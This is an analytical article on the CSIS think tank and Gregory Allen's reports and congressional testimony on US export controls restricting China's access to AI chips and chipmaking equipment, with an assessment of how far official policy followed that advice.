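# CSIS and US policy on AI and chips: testimony, citations and critics

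## CSIS, its AI center and the 2022 chip controls

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a private think tank in Washington. Since 2022 its analysts have advised Congress and federal agencies on how far the United States should limit China's access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Developers of large AI models need thousands of these chips working together in data centers, and American companies, especially Nvidia, design the most powerful ones. The US government has used that position through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad or require a licence for it.

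Much of the advice came from Gregory Allen, the founding director of CSIS's AI center. Its effect is harder to judge, because an agency can cite an expert to support a decision it has already made, and members of Congress can listen to experts whom no agency cites. Dates and authorship therefore matter a good deal.

### A think tank without positions

CSIS dates from 1962 and works on defense, geopolitics, economic security, technology and global development. In March 2026 it named Joseph Dunford, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, its next chief executive. He took over on May 7 from John Hamre, who had run CSIS for 26 years.

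CSIS reports carry a notice that the organisation "does not take specific policy positions" and that the views in them belong solely to their authors. Those authors often recommend policies, but CSIS itself has no view of chip controls, and its scholars can disagree about them. Allen called the 2022 controls an "astutely targeted step forward". Four years later his former colleague Charles Wessner, in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), wrote that such controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wanted targeted restrictions paired with sustained investment in US innovation. The two positions are compatible up to a point, but each on its own would give a reader a rather different impression of CSIS's position.

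Allen's background is in strategy and market analysis. He worked at the space company Blue Origin and was an adjunct fellow at another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. That think tank announced in 2019 that he was joining the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for speeding up the military's use of AI. He rose to director of strategy and policy there, oversaw the Defense Department's AI strategy and took part in talks with foreign governments and militaries, including China's. On April 14, 2022, CSIS announced his arrival as head of a new AI Governance Project.

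A year later, on April 3, 2023, CSIS launched a larger center, the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, and made Allen its director. Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur on CSIS's board of trustees, committed $5 million to it. Allen had already written his best-known report on chips in October 2022, with funding from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

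Aalok Mehta succeeded Allen as director in November 2025. Mehta had led policy on responsible AI at Google and, before that, US policy at OpenAI during the launch of ChatGPT. He had also worked on technology at the White House, the Federal Communications Commission and the House of Representatives, and his doctorate was on AI competition between the United States and China. CSIS (2025) set out an agenda for him that extends well beyond chips to data centers, the workforce and AI governance. Allen stayed on as a senior adviser and podcast host until April 2026, when he announced his departure in *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, and what he has published since leaving is not CSIS work. He now runs Decision Tree Research. SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, a speaker biography for a September 2026 event, describes it as an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic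 technologies.

### How a licence requirement becomes a ban

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the rules at issue. Whether an exporter needs a licence from BIS depends on the item, its destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a technical description. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that can receive US goods only under licence. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who belongs on the Entity List. A majority can add a name, but removing or changing one requires a unanimous vote.

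Whether an exporter gets a licence depends on the standard of review. Under a case-by-case standard, officials weigh each application on its facts, while under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. Allen described the effect of that presumption as a licence requirement "de jure" but a ban "de facto". He was right about the default, but officials can still approve a sale without taking the item off the control list. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the BIS rule that created the October 2022 controls, estimated that companies would file about 1,700 more applications a year, 1,600 of them for advanced chips and related computers and software.

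The foreign direct product rule extends American export law beyond goods that leave the United States to goods that other countries make with US technology. A chip made in Asia can fall under US jurisdiction because engineers designed it with American software or because the factory uses American machines. Every advanced chip factory in the world depends on some US equipment, so the rule reaches nearly all of them.

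### The October 2022 controls and Allen's reading of them

On September 1, 2022, news came out that the Commerce Department had restricted sales of Nvidia's and AMD's best AI chips to China. Critics replied that the policy would backfire because money that had gone to Nvidia would now go to Chinese chip designers, who would use it to catch up. BIS released the full controls on October 7 and formally published them on October 13 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. The comment period ran until December 12, so there are no earlier public comments to search for advice from Allen or anyone else.

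Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) mentions a statement that Taiwan's government made on October 8, after the Biden administration had adopted the rule, so the report cannot have caused the policy. It explained how the parts of the policy fit together. Allen thought the September critics had reasoned correctly about an incomplete policy. He argued that the full version had four parts, covering AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking equipment and the components of that equipment, and that each part blocked a way around the one before it.

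**AI chips.** The controls stop sales of the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, including an American company with a data center there. Earlier policy had tried to separate military buyers from commercial ones, but according to Allen, the Biden administration gave up on doing so. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers such as the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but the university obtained the same banned line of chips through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, made it even harder to separate the two kinds of buyer.

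He described the test for a controlled chip as two conditions that must both hold: at least 300 trillion operations per second (300 TOPS) and a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The connection speed agrees with the rule. The figure of 300 is a simplification, because BIS set no fixed number of operations. It multiplied TOPS by the bit length of each operation, roughly the size of the numbers that the chip handles, and drew the line at 4,800:

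TOPS × bit length ≥ 4,800, and transfer rate ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

Allen's figure of 300 TOPS matches the legal threshold only for 16-bit arithmetic. BIS multiplies a chip's TOPS by the bit length, and counts the highest product if the chip works at several bit lengths. A chip therefore reaches the threshold of 4,800 with 600 TOPS at 8 bits, or with 150 at 32 bits. A fast-connecting chip whose best result is 400 TOPS at 8 bits scores 3,200 and falls outside this control, although Allen's version would have covered it. One with 200 TOPS at 32 bits scores 6,400 and needs a licence, although Allen's version would have excluded it.

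The 2022 test included connection speed because large AI models run on many chips at once. A powerful processor with slow connections, such as one for a video game console, could still be sold. Designers could therefore avoid the controls by keeping most of a chip's computing power and slowing its connections. In October 2023, BIS changed the test to cover weaker chips that were still useful for training advanced AI, as Export Compliance Daily reported. In November 2026, it added controls on remote access to computing power in certain foreign data centers, which the law firm Wiley Rein described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

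The September critics expected buyers who could not get Nvidia's chips to turn to Chinese designers. Allen cited an estimate by Fubon Securities that Nvidia made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. It owed that share partly to CUDA, the software platform on which programmers build for its chips. A customer who leaves CUDA has to solve again many problems that CUDA already solves. A ban gives all of Nvidia's Chinese customers a reason to share that work, which few would take on alone.

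The controls also target Chinese chip design. Engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out chips with billions of transistors, and the three leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, all have their headquarters in the United States (though Germany's Siemens owns Mentor). Chinese organisations on the Entity List already faced a presumption of denial when they tried to buy this software, but they could use pirated copies or ones they had bought earlier. The October rule added a restriction on manufacturing. Under the foreign direct product rule, a plant abroad that relies on US software or machines needs a licence to make high-end AI or supercomputing chips for a Chinese designer, and a plant that tries to do so without one risks losing its supply of American equipment. The label "design software" is therefore slightly misleading, because this part of the controls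 mainly takes effect when a finished design needs a manufacturer.

BIS applied an even broader version to 28 Chinese organisations that it had put on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. Allen called them chip design and supercomputing firms and wrote that the controls were meant to put them out of business. The rule's list is more mixed. It includes the chip designer Phytium and seven national supercomputing centers, but also organisations whose main business is not chip design, such as the Harbin Institute of Technology, the camera maker Dahua and the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. Allen was surprised that the list omitted Cambricon, a capable designer of AI chips whose customers included suppliers of supercomputers to the Chinese military.

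**Chipmaking equipment.** One route remained. A Chinese company could design a chip with pirated software and have it made inside China, on older machines. Huawei had announced a plan along these lines. The controls answer it by cutting off chipmaking equipment, with thresholds that differ by type of chip:

| Type of chip | Factories in China that BIS treats as advanced |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | Non-planar transistors, or a 16/14-nanometer process or smaller |
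| DRAM (short-term memory) | 18-nanometer half-pitch or smaller |
| NAND (storage) | 128 layers or more |

Allen's figures here match the rule. Exporting certain advanced machines to anywhere in China requires a licence. For a factory that already makes chips beyond these thresholds, the requirement covers every item under US jurisdiction, including old machines and spare parts. American citizens and companies also need a licence to service equipment there, even if the equipment is foreign. Allen considered the servicing restriction important because chipmaking machines need constant attention from the supplier's engineers.

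SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, was already producing at 14 nanometers, and Allen read the controls as an attempt to close that production line. American policy had traditionally aimed to keep China about two generations behind, but Allen concluded that the government now wanted to push China below the level it had already reached. He also saw two limits to the controls. Chinese companies had been stockpiling equipment in anticipation, and nobody could yet measure the effect. The rule also allowed case-by-case review for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain partner countries. Allen expected this to help win over South Korea, whose chipmakers had invested heavily in China.

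**Equipment components.** China's remaining option would be to build the machines itself. BIS therefore required licences, again with a presumption of denial, for items used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. Allen considered this the most durable of the four American advantages. Without US components, he wrote, Chinese toolmakers would have to repeat seven decades of work by the US industry.

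The text of the rule supports this account of how the four parts interlock, but Allen's account of the motive goes further than the text. BIS justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation, its weapons design (including nuclear weapons) and its surveillance of its own citizens. Allen wrote of "actively strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry" with "an intent to kill". Those are his words, not the government's. He inferred the motive from the breadth of the measures, which is reasonable because BIS openly meant to limit China's ability to make advanced chips.

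Allen also used the report to recommend next steps to the administration, early enough to influence later decisions. The controls applied by location, not ownership, so a Chinese cloud company could still buy restricted chips for a data center in India. He imagined several such companies ordering 10 percent more chips than they needed for dozens of foreign sites and smuggling the surplus into China. He wanted the Commerce Department to put every Chinese designer of AI chips on the Entity List and to be able to add names as fast as Chinese firms could set up shell companies. He asked the government to examine China's growing capacity in older chips, which cars and washing machines still use, and to check that the Pentagon's research agency was not funding open-source alternatives to American chip design tools. He warned that the controls were "fundamentally unilateral" and needed the cooperation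 of Europe, Japan and South Korea.

Allen put BIS last and suggested that it might matter most. The bureau had to enforce a much larger set of rules against opponents who stood to gain billions of dollars by evading them, while most of its recent budget increase had gone to unrelated tasks such as regulating exports of small firearms. He asked for more money and staff, and for more help from the intelligence agencies.

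## What Gregory Allen told Congress

Six months after his October 2022 report, Allen repeated its call for a stronger BIS in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China. By the end of 2025 he had also addressed a Senate forum and three congressional subcommittees. At the four formal hearings he said he spoke for himself, not for CSIS.

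### Enforcement, AI licences and the Pentagon

The commission met on April 13, 2023, to consider what China's pursuit of defense technologies meant for export controls and investment screening. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Allen (2023) told it that domestic surveillance was China's most significant security use of AI. He said Chinese officials had learned from surveillance how to run large AI programs, but that facial data does not help train a missile to find its target, and that China might have no data advantage for some military uses. He also reported that the Pentagon had tried twice to discuss the risks of military AI with China's armed forces. The Chinese side refused both times, although Allen gave a presentation on the subject at the second attempt, in 2021.

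His main recommendation was that Congress tighten enforcement of the chip controls. Smugglers can still complete a sale that the law forbids, and former officials had told CSIS that the Russian and Chinese militaries could set up a shell company in days, while exposing one could take years. BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. Allen asked for another $44.6 million a year:

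- $25 million, for five years, for modern data systems and analysts
- $18.4 million for 48 more enforcement positions, because better analysis would identify more suspects than the existing agents could visit
- $1.2 million for classified office space

The request came from a CSIS study Allen wrote with Emily Benson and William Reinsch. They interviewed current and former BIS staff and compared the costs of similar projects at other agencies. That is decent evidence for the state of the bureau's computers. Allen had much less evidence for his prediction that modest spending could make analysts five to ten times more productive, and he soon toned it down to "significant improvements".

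He used the softer wording on September 19, 2023, before the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on emerging threats and spending, whose members had asked about the dangers of advanced technology in general. In *Advanced Technology* (2023), Allen argued that falling costs were putting military capabilities within reach of small groups. During the battle of Mosul in 2016, for example, the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in one month, typically with commercial models that cost about $650. He saw similar trends in genetic engineering and in forged video and audio.

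Allen repeated the budget request there. He also proposed that the government license the most advanced AI models and require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who use their computers to develop or run such models. He did not repeat the licensing proposal in his later written statements.

The Senate next invited Allen to its AI Insight Forum on national security. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had announced at CSIS that the Senate would hold the forums to help it prepare AI legislation. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Allen hardly discussed chips. He wanted Congress to fund shared computing infrastructure for military AI, create programs with their own budgets for a few important uses, let field commands take part in testing, and reward technical skill in promotions. The invitation is therefore some evidence of his standing in the Senate, but very little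 evidence of how influential his views on China were.

### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million paid for

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released AI models that seemed to rival the best American ones at a small fraction of the cost. Many commentators concluded that export controls had failed. On April 8 a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek. Representative Brian Babin, the full committee's chairman, asked what the model had cost and where the chips came from. Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked who funded CSIS and its AI center, according to Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarises hearings.

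The famous cost figure came from DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model. Allen, in *DeepSeek*, his written testimony, reproduced the calculation:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5,576,000

A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, and $2 is its estimated price. The sum covers the final, successful training run of one model. It leaves out the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek's engineers used to work out how to set up that run, as well as the computing needed to run the model for users afterwards. Allen said it also left out post-training, the later stage that refines a model's answers. He was slightly wrong, because DeepSeek's paper includes about 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training in the total, but at $2 an hour those come to only $10,000.

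For comparison, Allen cited an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent, the trading firm High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. Their equipment supposedly included 10,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which at full use could supply 2,788,000 GPU-hours in under twelve days. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources. Its figure isn't the price of V3 either, since servers outlast a single model and a trading firm has other uses for them. Still, the two figures show why $5.6 million shouldn't be compared with an American company's whole development budget.

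Allen judged DeepSeek's January models comparable to the best American models of the previous summer. He saw "some merit" in the claim that controls had failed to restrain China, but rejected the idea that developers no longer needed large numbers of advanced chips.

DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia made because the 2022 rule did not restrict powerful chips with slow connections. Government sources told Allen that officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a 2017 chip, the V100, and had assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new product for China. Instead, Nvidia blew fuses in finished A100 chips, which slowed their connections but left their processing power intact. The H800 was a similarly reduced version of the more powerful H100.

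Former officials said the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but BIS did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, though the figure covers all its products and nobody has published the H800's share. The rule's dates and Nvidia's revenue are on the public record, but the account of what officials expected, and when they realised their mistake, relies on people Allen did not name.

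Allen could not say whether DeepSeek had also used banned chips. The analyst Ben Thompson had pointed out that many of DeepSeek's technical innovations made sense only for chips with slow connections. This is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s but, as Allen noted, it does not prove that the company used nothing else.

### "Attack without the surprise"

Allen told the House panel that the agencies keep making the same mistake. Some officials want a surprise control and others want no control, so they compromise on an "attack without the surprise", which he called "the worst of all the choices you could have made". His example, reported in Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities*, was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors. The government let its plans become known in July 2024 but did not issue the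 controls until December. In those five months, Allen said, Huawei stockpiled enough to last several years.

An export control has no effect until the buyer's stockpile runs out, so each month of warning can delay that effect by much more than a month if the buyer has enough money and the supplier has enough goods. But the United States suffers the diplomatic and commercial harm from the start. In CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI*, Allen complains that the country was incurring "all of the costs" of an aggressive policy for a fraction of the possible benefits.

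Secrecy would have helped with the memory chips but not with the H800, where the trouble was a badly drawn threshold and a slow correction. Allen's most detailed example of stockpiling also fits poorly with the argument for secrecy. Two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought more American machines than they could use because they expected further controls. He quoted a source who called this a "buy everything you can, while you can" strategy. The companies didn't need a leak from Washington, since after several rounds of restrictions any Chinese chipmaker could guess that more would come.

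The two companies had bought the machines legally. They told American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometers, and they denied any connection with Huawei. BIS restricted this equipment by user and purpose, so some factories in China could buy it while others could not. According to Allen's sources, the companies then sold machines to SMIC, which needed them for a more advanced production line. They negotiated the sale in late 2024 and completed it in early 2025. A countrywide ban would have stopped the original purchases if it had taken effect before the companies ordered, even if BIS had announced it most of a year in advance.

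This account matters because Allen considered Chinese chip production a greater threat than DeepSeek. It comes almost entirely from unnamed industry sources. Government officials confirmed only that companies in such circumstances could often buy without a licence. The industry sources also told Allen that SMIC expected to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. He calculated that this would be enough for millions of Huawei's Ascend AI chips a year if SMIC made nothing else, which he thought unlikely.

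In December, according to MeriTalk, Senator Chris Coons cited a very different number from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had told Congress that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips a year. Both Allen and Lutnick could be right, since Allen was describing the upper limit of planned capacity and Lutnick was describing what China could actually produce. But the gap is large, and the wafer forecast is a lead to check rather than a measurement.

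Imposing controls by surprise can also strain relations with allies. Representative Zoe Lofgren asked Allen what American controls could achieve if foreign companies were free to sell China the same things. He replied that the Biden administration had worked hard to bring allies along, but that this took time. Washington could act faster by applying the foreign direct product rule to allied companies' machines, though he warned that allies would find this "incredibly imposing" and might design American parts out of their products. Talks with allies can therefore make a control effective, but they can also reveal it in advance. Allen recognised both problems but did not explain how to avoid the trade-off.

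He was more definite about BIS. Its budget had fallen after inflation since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while its workload had grown, and he again described a larger budget as the best available return on national security spending. The other witnesses looked beyond export controls. Patrick, reporting for the South China Morning Post, concluded from the hearing that controls alone would not keep the United States ahead and that the country also had to fund research.

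### The case for selling to China, and Allen's reply

By Allen's last appearance, the debate had shifted from how to enforce the controls to whether to keep them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) lists four witnesses for December 2: Allen, Tarun Chhabra of the AI company Anthropic, the chip historian Chris Miller and James Mulvenon, a specialist on China's military. All four opposed selling China Nvidia's H200 or its newer Blackwell chips, according to New Kerala's *US Sees India as Key AI Partner Amid Growing China Challenge*. Allen also opposed letting Chinese companies rent American computing power remotely, because they would use it to build their own platforms and then drop the American suppliers.

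In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) called the effort to deny China advanced chips and the means to make them the most significant American move in the AI race. He wrote that if the Biden administration had not blocked chip exports, it was "possible, perhaps even likely" that the first cluster of a million AI chips would be in China. He was less careful when speaking to senators, telling them that without the export controls the largest data centers would already be there.

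Both versions are counterfactuals. Allen supported his argument by quoting Chinese executives, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been his problem and that chip bans were. Such remarks are good evidence of a shortage, but they cannot establish where a million chips would have gone.

In mid-2019, Huawei launched an AI chip that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made on a 7-nanometer process, a year before Nvidia sold a comparable one. New American restrictions in 2020 cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it could not meet demand. Allen described the interruption as temporary. He had told the House in April that TSMC later made a significant number of chips for Huawei, which had ordered them through shell companies.

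Allen then addressed two common arguments against the controls. The first is that American companies reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, so a ban weakens the firms that sustain the American lead. The second is that a ban gives Chinese companies and officials a stronger reason to fund domestic competitors. He answered that critics who make either argument assume China's strategy depends mainly on what the United States does. This is a fair reply to the second argument, but it largely misses the first, because a lost sale reduces an American company's income whatever China's strategy is.

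The United States never restricted exports of the machines that make silicon solar cells, yet China came to dominate production of both the cells and the machines. Tesla helped China's electric car industry by opening a factory in Shanghai, buying more than 95 percent of the factory's parts from local suppliers and training Chinese workers. By April 2024, most of its early Chinese employees were working for Chinese rivals, according to a New York Times report that Allen cited. Documents and press reports support these facts, which refute the idea that open trade always keeps China dependent.

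Allen's solar and car examples do not show that export controls have no effect on the speed of China's progress. He chose two industries in which China succeeded, and left out any in which open trade kept Chinese buyers with foreign suppliers. He also said that chipmaking equipment is far more complex than solar equipment, which makes solar a poor guide to chips. He cited the research firm Bernstein, which expected China to beat its 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. From this he concluded that technical and market complexity predicts China's progress better than export controls do. But Washington deliberately restricts what is hardest to copy, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Allen warned against "unwarranted certainty" about what controls would have done in solar and cars.

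The memory maker YMTC began replacing American technology in 2019. Nikkei Asia reported that more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC then, and Allen attributed the effort to fear of future ones. The example shows that a Chinese company will pursue self-reliance before anyone bans it from buying foreign technology. But the fear came from an American action in April 2018, when Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Allen wrote that this made a "massive impression" on China's political and business leaders.

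He conceded that there was "strong evidence" that the controls had made China's government and companies want better domestic equipment, but maintained that wanting it is different from getting it faster. That is true, although employing 800 full-time staff goes beyond wanting. His better argument is that the shock of 2018 is irreversible. He believed that no American policy could now persuade China to give up self-reliance, and if so, relaxing the controls would not restore the old level of trust. But new restrictions could still add to the pressure for self-reliance, so the critics' argument still has some force.

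On revenue, Allen quoted Roger Dassen, chief financial officer of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Dassen told investors in July 2024 that ASML bases its sales forecasts on global demand for wafers, and that it "doesn't matter" which country produces them. Allen inferred that export controls had moved demand for advanced machines to places such as Taiwan and South Korea without destroying it, while China bought more of the older types.

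The quotation is on record, but it describes how one company models its sales. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, so any chipmaker that needs one has to buy from it. An American toolmaker with Japanese competitors cannot assume that customers will buy from it. Dassen's remark also does not cover AI chips. For those, Allen had offered a more useful fact in April, when he said that a shortage of TSMC's manufacturing capacity was holding back Nvidia's growth. While that shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell other customers much of what it cannot sell to China.

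Finally, Allen asked senators to imagine the United States offering to sell China as many nuclear submarines as it wanted. By the critics' logic, the income would strengthen American shipbuilders, Chinese investment would fall and the American lead would grow. Allen thought this plainly absurd, because China would assume that the sales might stop. It would buy the submarines, take them apart, pass the technology to its own shipyards and keep funding those shipyards.

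The submarine comparison is persuasive as an argument about China's likely behavior, but the sale seems absurd largely because a nuclear submarine is a weapon. The United States would refuse to sell one to a rival even if the sale widened the American technological lead, so the refusal is weak evidence about whether the critics are right on revenue and investment. AI chips, unlike submarines, have a large civilian market and customers who write software that ties them to Nvidia. A Chinese engineer who takes a chip apart still needs a factory able to make it.

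Allen admitted that the comparison was extreme, and he may have devised it for chipmaking equipment alone. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, the text that CSIS published, applies it only to that equipment and refers to a review of Chinese policy "at the beginning of this paper", but the testimony has no such review. Allen probably adapted an earlier paper about equipment, and he added AI chips in the Senate's version.

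The comparison works better for equipment, because a company that copies a machine gains the means to make its own chips. Allen conceded in the same testimony that the government had implemented its strategy badly, and that the controls had at different times "both helped and hindered" Chinese companies. He wanted officials to stop trying to change China's goals and instead make those goals as expensive and complicated as possible to reach. He thought this mattered most for equipment because China, he told the senators, could already design decent chips but could not make them.

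## How CSIS analysis was used, and whether policy followed

### Citations in official reports

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited Allen's April 2023 testimony in its annual report to Congress seven months later. *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), a section of that report, cites him in at least fourteen endnotes. Thirteen refer to the testimony and one to his October 2022 report.

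All fourteen appear in the pages on China's military use of AI. The Commission relied on Allen for the point that Chinese officers and engineers commonly see AI in warfare as inevitable and believe that adopting it early could help China leap ahead of the United States. It also cited him on a list of 35 technological "chokepoints", seven of them related to chips, that Chinese state media published in 2018. It quoted only one passage at length, his warning that facial recognition data would not help China much with missiles or drones.

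In another endnote, the Commission cites only Allen for its claim that Nvidia and AMD together held 95 percent of China's market for graphics processors, the chips on which developers train almost all AI models. In the 2022 CSIS report, Allen had given 95 percent as a securities firm's estimate of Nvidia's share alone. The two figures probably have the same origin.

On export controls, the Commission's text quotes other people, including the chip analyst Dylan Patel. He argued that American toolmakers could still sell China nearly everything they offered, because most machines for making 7-nanometer chips also work for 28-nanometer ones. The Commission thought the October 2022 controls were meant to hold China's chipmaking at its current level, while Allen thought the government wanted to push it below that level.

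The section makes four recommendations:

- hearings on a single export licensing system
- wider powers for the committee that reviews foreign investment
- a framework for judging the risks of Chinese electronics
- an official evaluation of whether the chip controls worked

Allen's request for another $44.6 million a year for BIS is not among them, although the Commission described the same problem. BIS issued 41,446 licences in fiscal 2021, but officials checked how buyers used the goods in only 1,030 cases, about 2.5 percent.

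The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, used CSIS in much the same way. Its *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) cites three CSIS publications. A March 2023 article by Allen and Benson supports a sentence on American negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands. Allen's December 2024 analysis helps explain how new memory chip controls reached South Korean companies in China. A 2020 brief by Scott Livingston documents how Huawei sold its phone business, Honor, to a state-backed group, after which Honor could buy American technology again.

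These citations are for facts. A shared argument is weaker evidence of influence than a footnote, as the same report shows. In it, the Congressional Research Service warns that BIS takes so long to prepare controls that Chinese companies can see them coming and stockpile. Allen made this complaint to the House in April 2025, but the Service cited two earlier sources, a Wall Street Journal column from February 2024 and a Stanford analysis from February 2025. The report's options for Congress include more reporting by BIS but not a larger budget.

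Allen's work on the controls came too late to shape the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. Congress authorised the subsidies in January 2021 and funded them in August 2022, two months before his report. Any CSIS contribution to the Act would have to have come from other scholars there who study American manufacturing, such as Wessner.

### Events and staff

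Schumer presented his plan for AI legislation at CSIS on June 21, 2023. The event gave CSIS publicity, and Schumer later invited Allen to one of the forums he announced there. But the plan was Schumer's own and dealt mainly with domestic AI rules.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, discussed the White House's AI Action Plan at CSIS at the end of July 2025, after the administration had published it. The plan promoted exports of American chips, models and software to allied countries. Such an event lets a think tank question an official in public and may influence how he carries out the policy, but this one came too late to shape the plan itself.

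CSIS was not the only think tank to host government officials. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, explained the October 2022 controls at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) less than three weeks after their release, according to a CNAS transcript (2022).

Staff who move between government and think tanks could also bring CSIS ideas into policy, though less visibly. Kevin Kurland was a senior export enforcement official at BIS before he wrote for CSIS. Reinsch, who worked with Allen on the BIS budget study, had run the bureau's predecessor in the 1990s, and Allen came from the Pentagon. Their experience helps explain why CSIS writes about BIS in such detail, but because all three worked in government before they published at CSIS, it doesn't show that CSIS ideas reached government. A CSIS scholar who joined BIS and then carried out a CSIS proposal would be much better evidence.

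The budget study also shows how hard it can be to tell whose idea a recommendation was. It drew on interviews with BIS staff, so if the bureau's leaders agreed with it, they may just have recognised their own employees' complaints. CSIS could still help by estimating the cost of the solution and repeating the proposal to Congress, which a civil servant cannot easily do in public.

### Advice that came before the policy

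Allen made several recommendations early enough to influence later decisions:

| Allen's advice | Date | Government action | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese AI chip designers on the Entity List | October 2022 | BIS added 21 companies in the AI chip business | December 2022 |
| Close the gap for Chinese companies' data centers abroad | October 2022 | BIS applied some controls worldwide to companies with Chinese headquarters | October 2023 |
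| Win the cooperation of allies | October 2022 | Japan and the Netherlands agreed to related controls | Early 2023 |
| Give BIS $44.6 million more a year | April 2023 | BIS's budget was lower after inflation than in 2022 | As of April 2025 |
| Refuse to sell China the H200 | December 2, 2025 | President Trump decided to allow sales | December 8, 2025 |
| Stop Chinese companies renting American computing power | December 2025 | BIS restricted remote access through foreign data centers | November 2026 |

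The first two rows are the closest matches. In October 2022 Allen was surprised that BIS had left Cambricon off its list of targeted companies, and in December BIS added it to the Entity List. But officials may well have started before Allen published, because two months is a short time for several departments to identify 21 companies and agree on the evidence against them.

The October 2023 change came a year after he warned about Chinese cloud companies with data centers in places such as India. His advice had time to influence the change, but anyone else who read the original rule could also have noticed that it applied by location, and BIS had extended the public comment period to January 31, 2023. The Review Commission and the Congressional Research Service both describe how the controls expanded, and neither credits an outside adviser.

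Officials were thinking about allies before Allen wrote about them. In 2021 Jeremy Pelter, then acting head of BIS, told the Review Commission that the bureau did not want to control new technologies before its partners did. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, said in *Kevin Wolf Testimony* that allied governments needed broader legal powers and more staff to impose such controls, and that they would act only if they believed their own security required it.

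Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement with Washington in early 2023. Allen and Benson's March article, written after the governments had made the deal, tried to work out its terms from public clues. The resulting controls were narrower than the American rules. The United States had stopped its citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, but neither Japan nor the Netherlands did the same. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* adds that Dutch controls covered only a few products and did not name China as a country of concern.

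In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted countries whose controls matched American policy. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* identifies Japan and the Netherlands as countries the exemption was designed to reward. The exemption gave allies less reason to design American parts out of their equipment, but BIS adopted it four months before Allen warned the House of that danger.

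Allen's advice on funding for BIS had produced little by April 2025. The Review Commission later proposed a different remedy, asking Congress to consider merging BIS with the Treasury's sanctions office and other bodies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. A merger might improve coordination, but it would not by itself add investigators.

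BIS did not become much faster either. After October 2022, it took a year to close the gap that had allowed H800 sales to China and another fourteen months to restrict high-bandwidth memory. In 2025, BIS reportedly held back measures against China during the tariff talks, a new cause of delay that a larger staff could not have removed.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Allen testified to the House on April 8, 2025. In a filing dated the next day, Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The hearing cannot have caused the licence requirement, because an agency does not prepare one overnight. The H20 was already a natural target. It had less raw processing power than the H100, but its fast memory made it useful for running AI models, and BIS had restricted that type of memory in December.

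The requirement stopped acting as a ban in August, when BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip and the companies agreed to give the government 15 percent of the proceeds. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, had objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on July 18, and five Democratic senators, including Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, did the same ten days later. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a separate law bars BIS from charging fees for licences.

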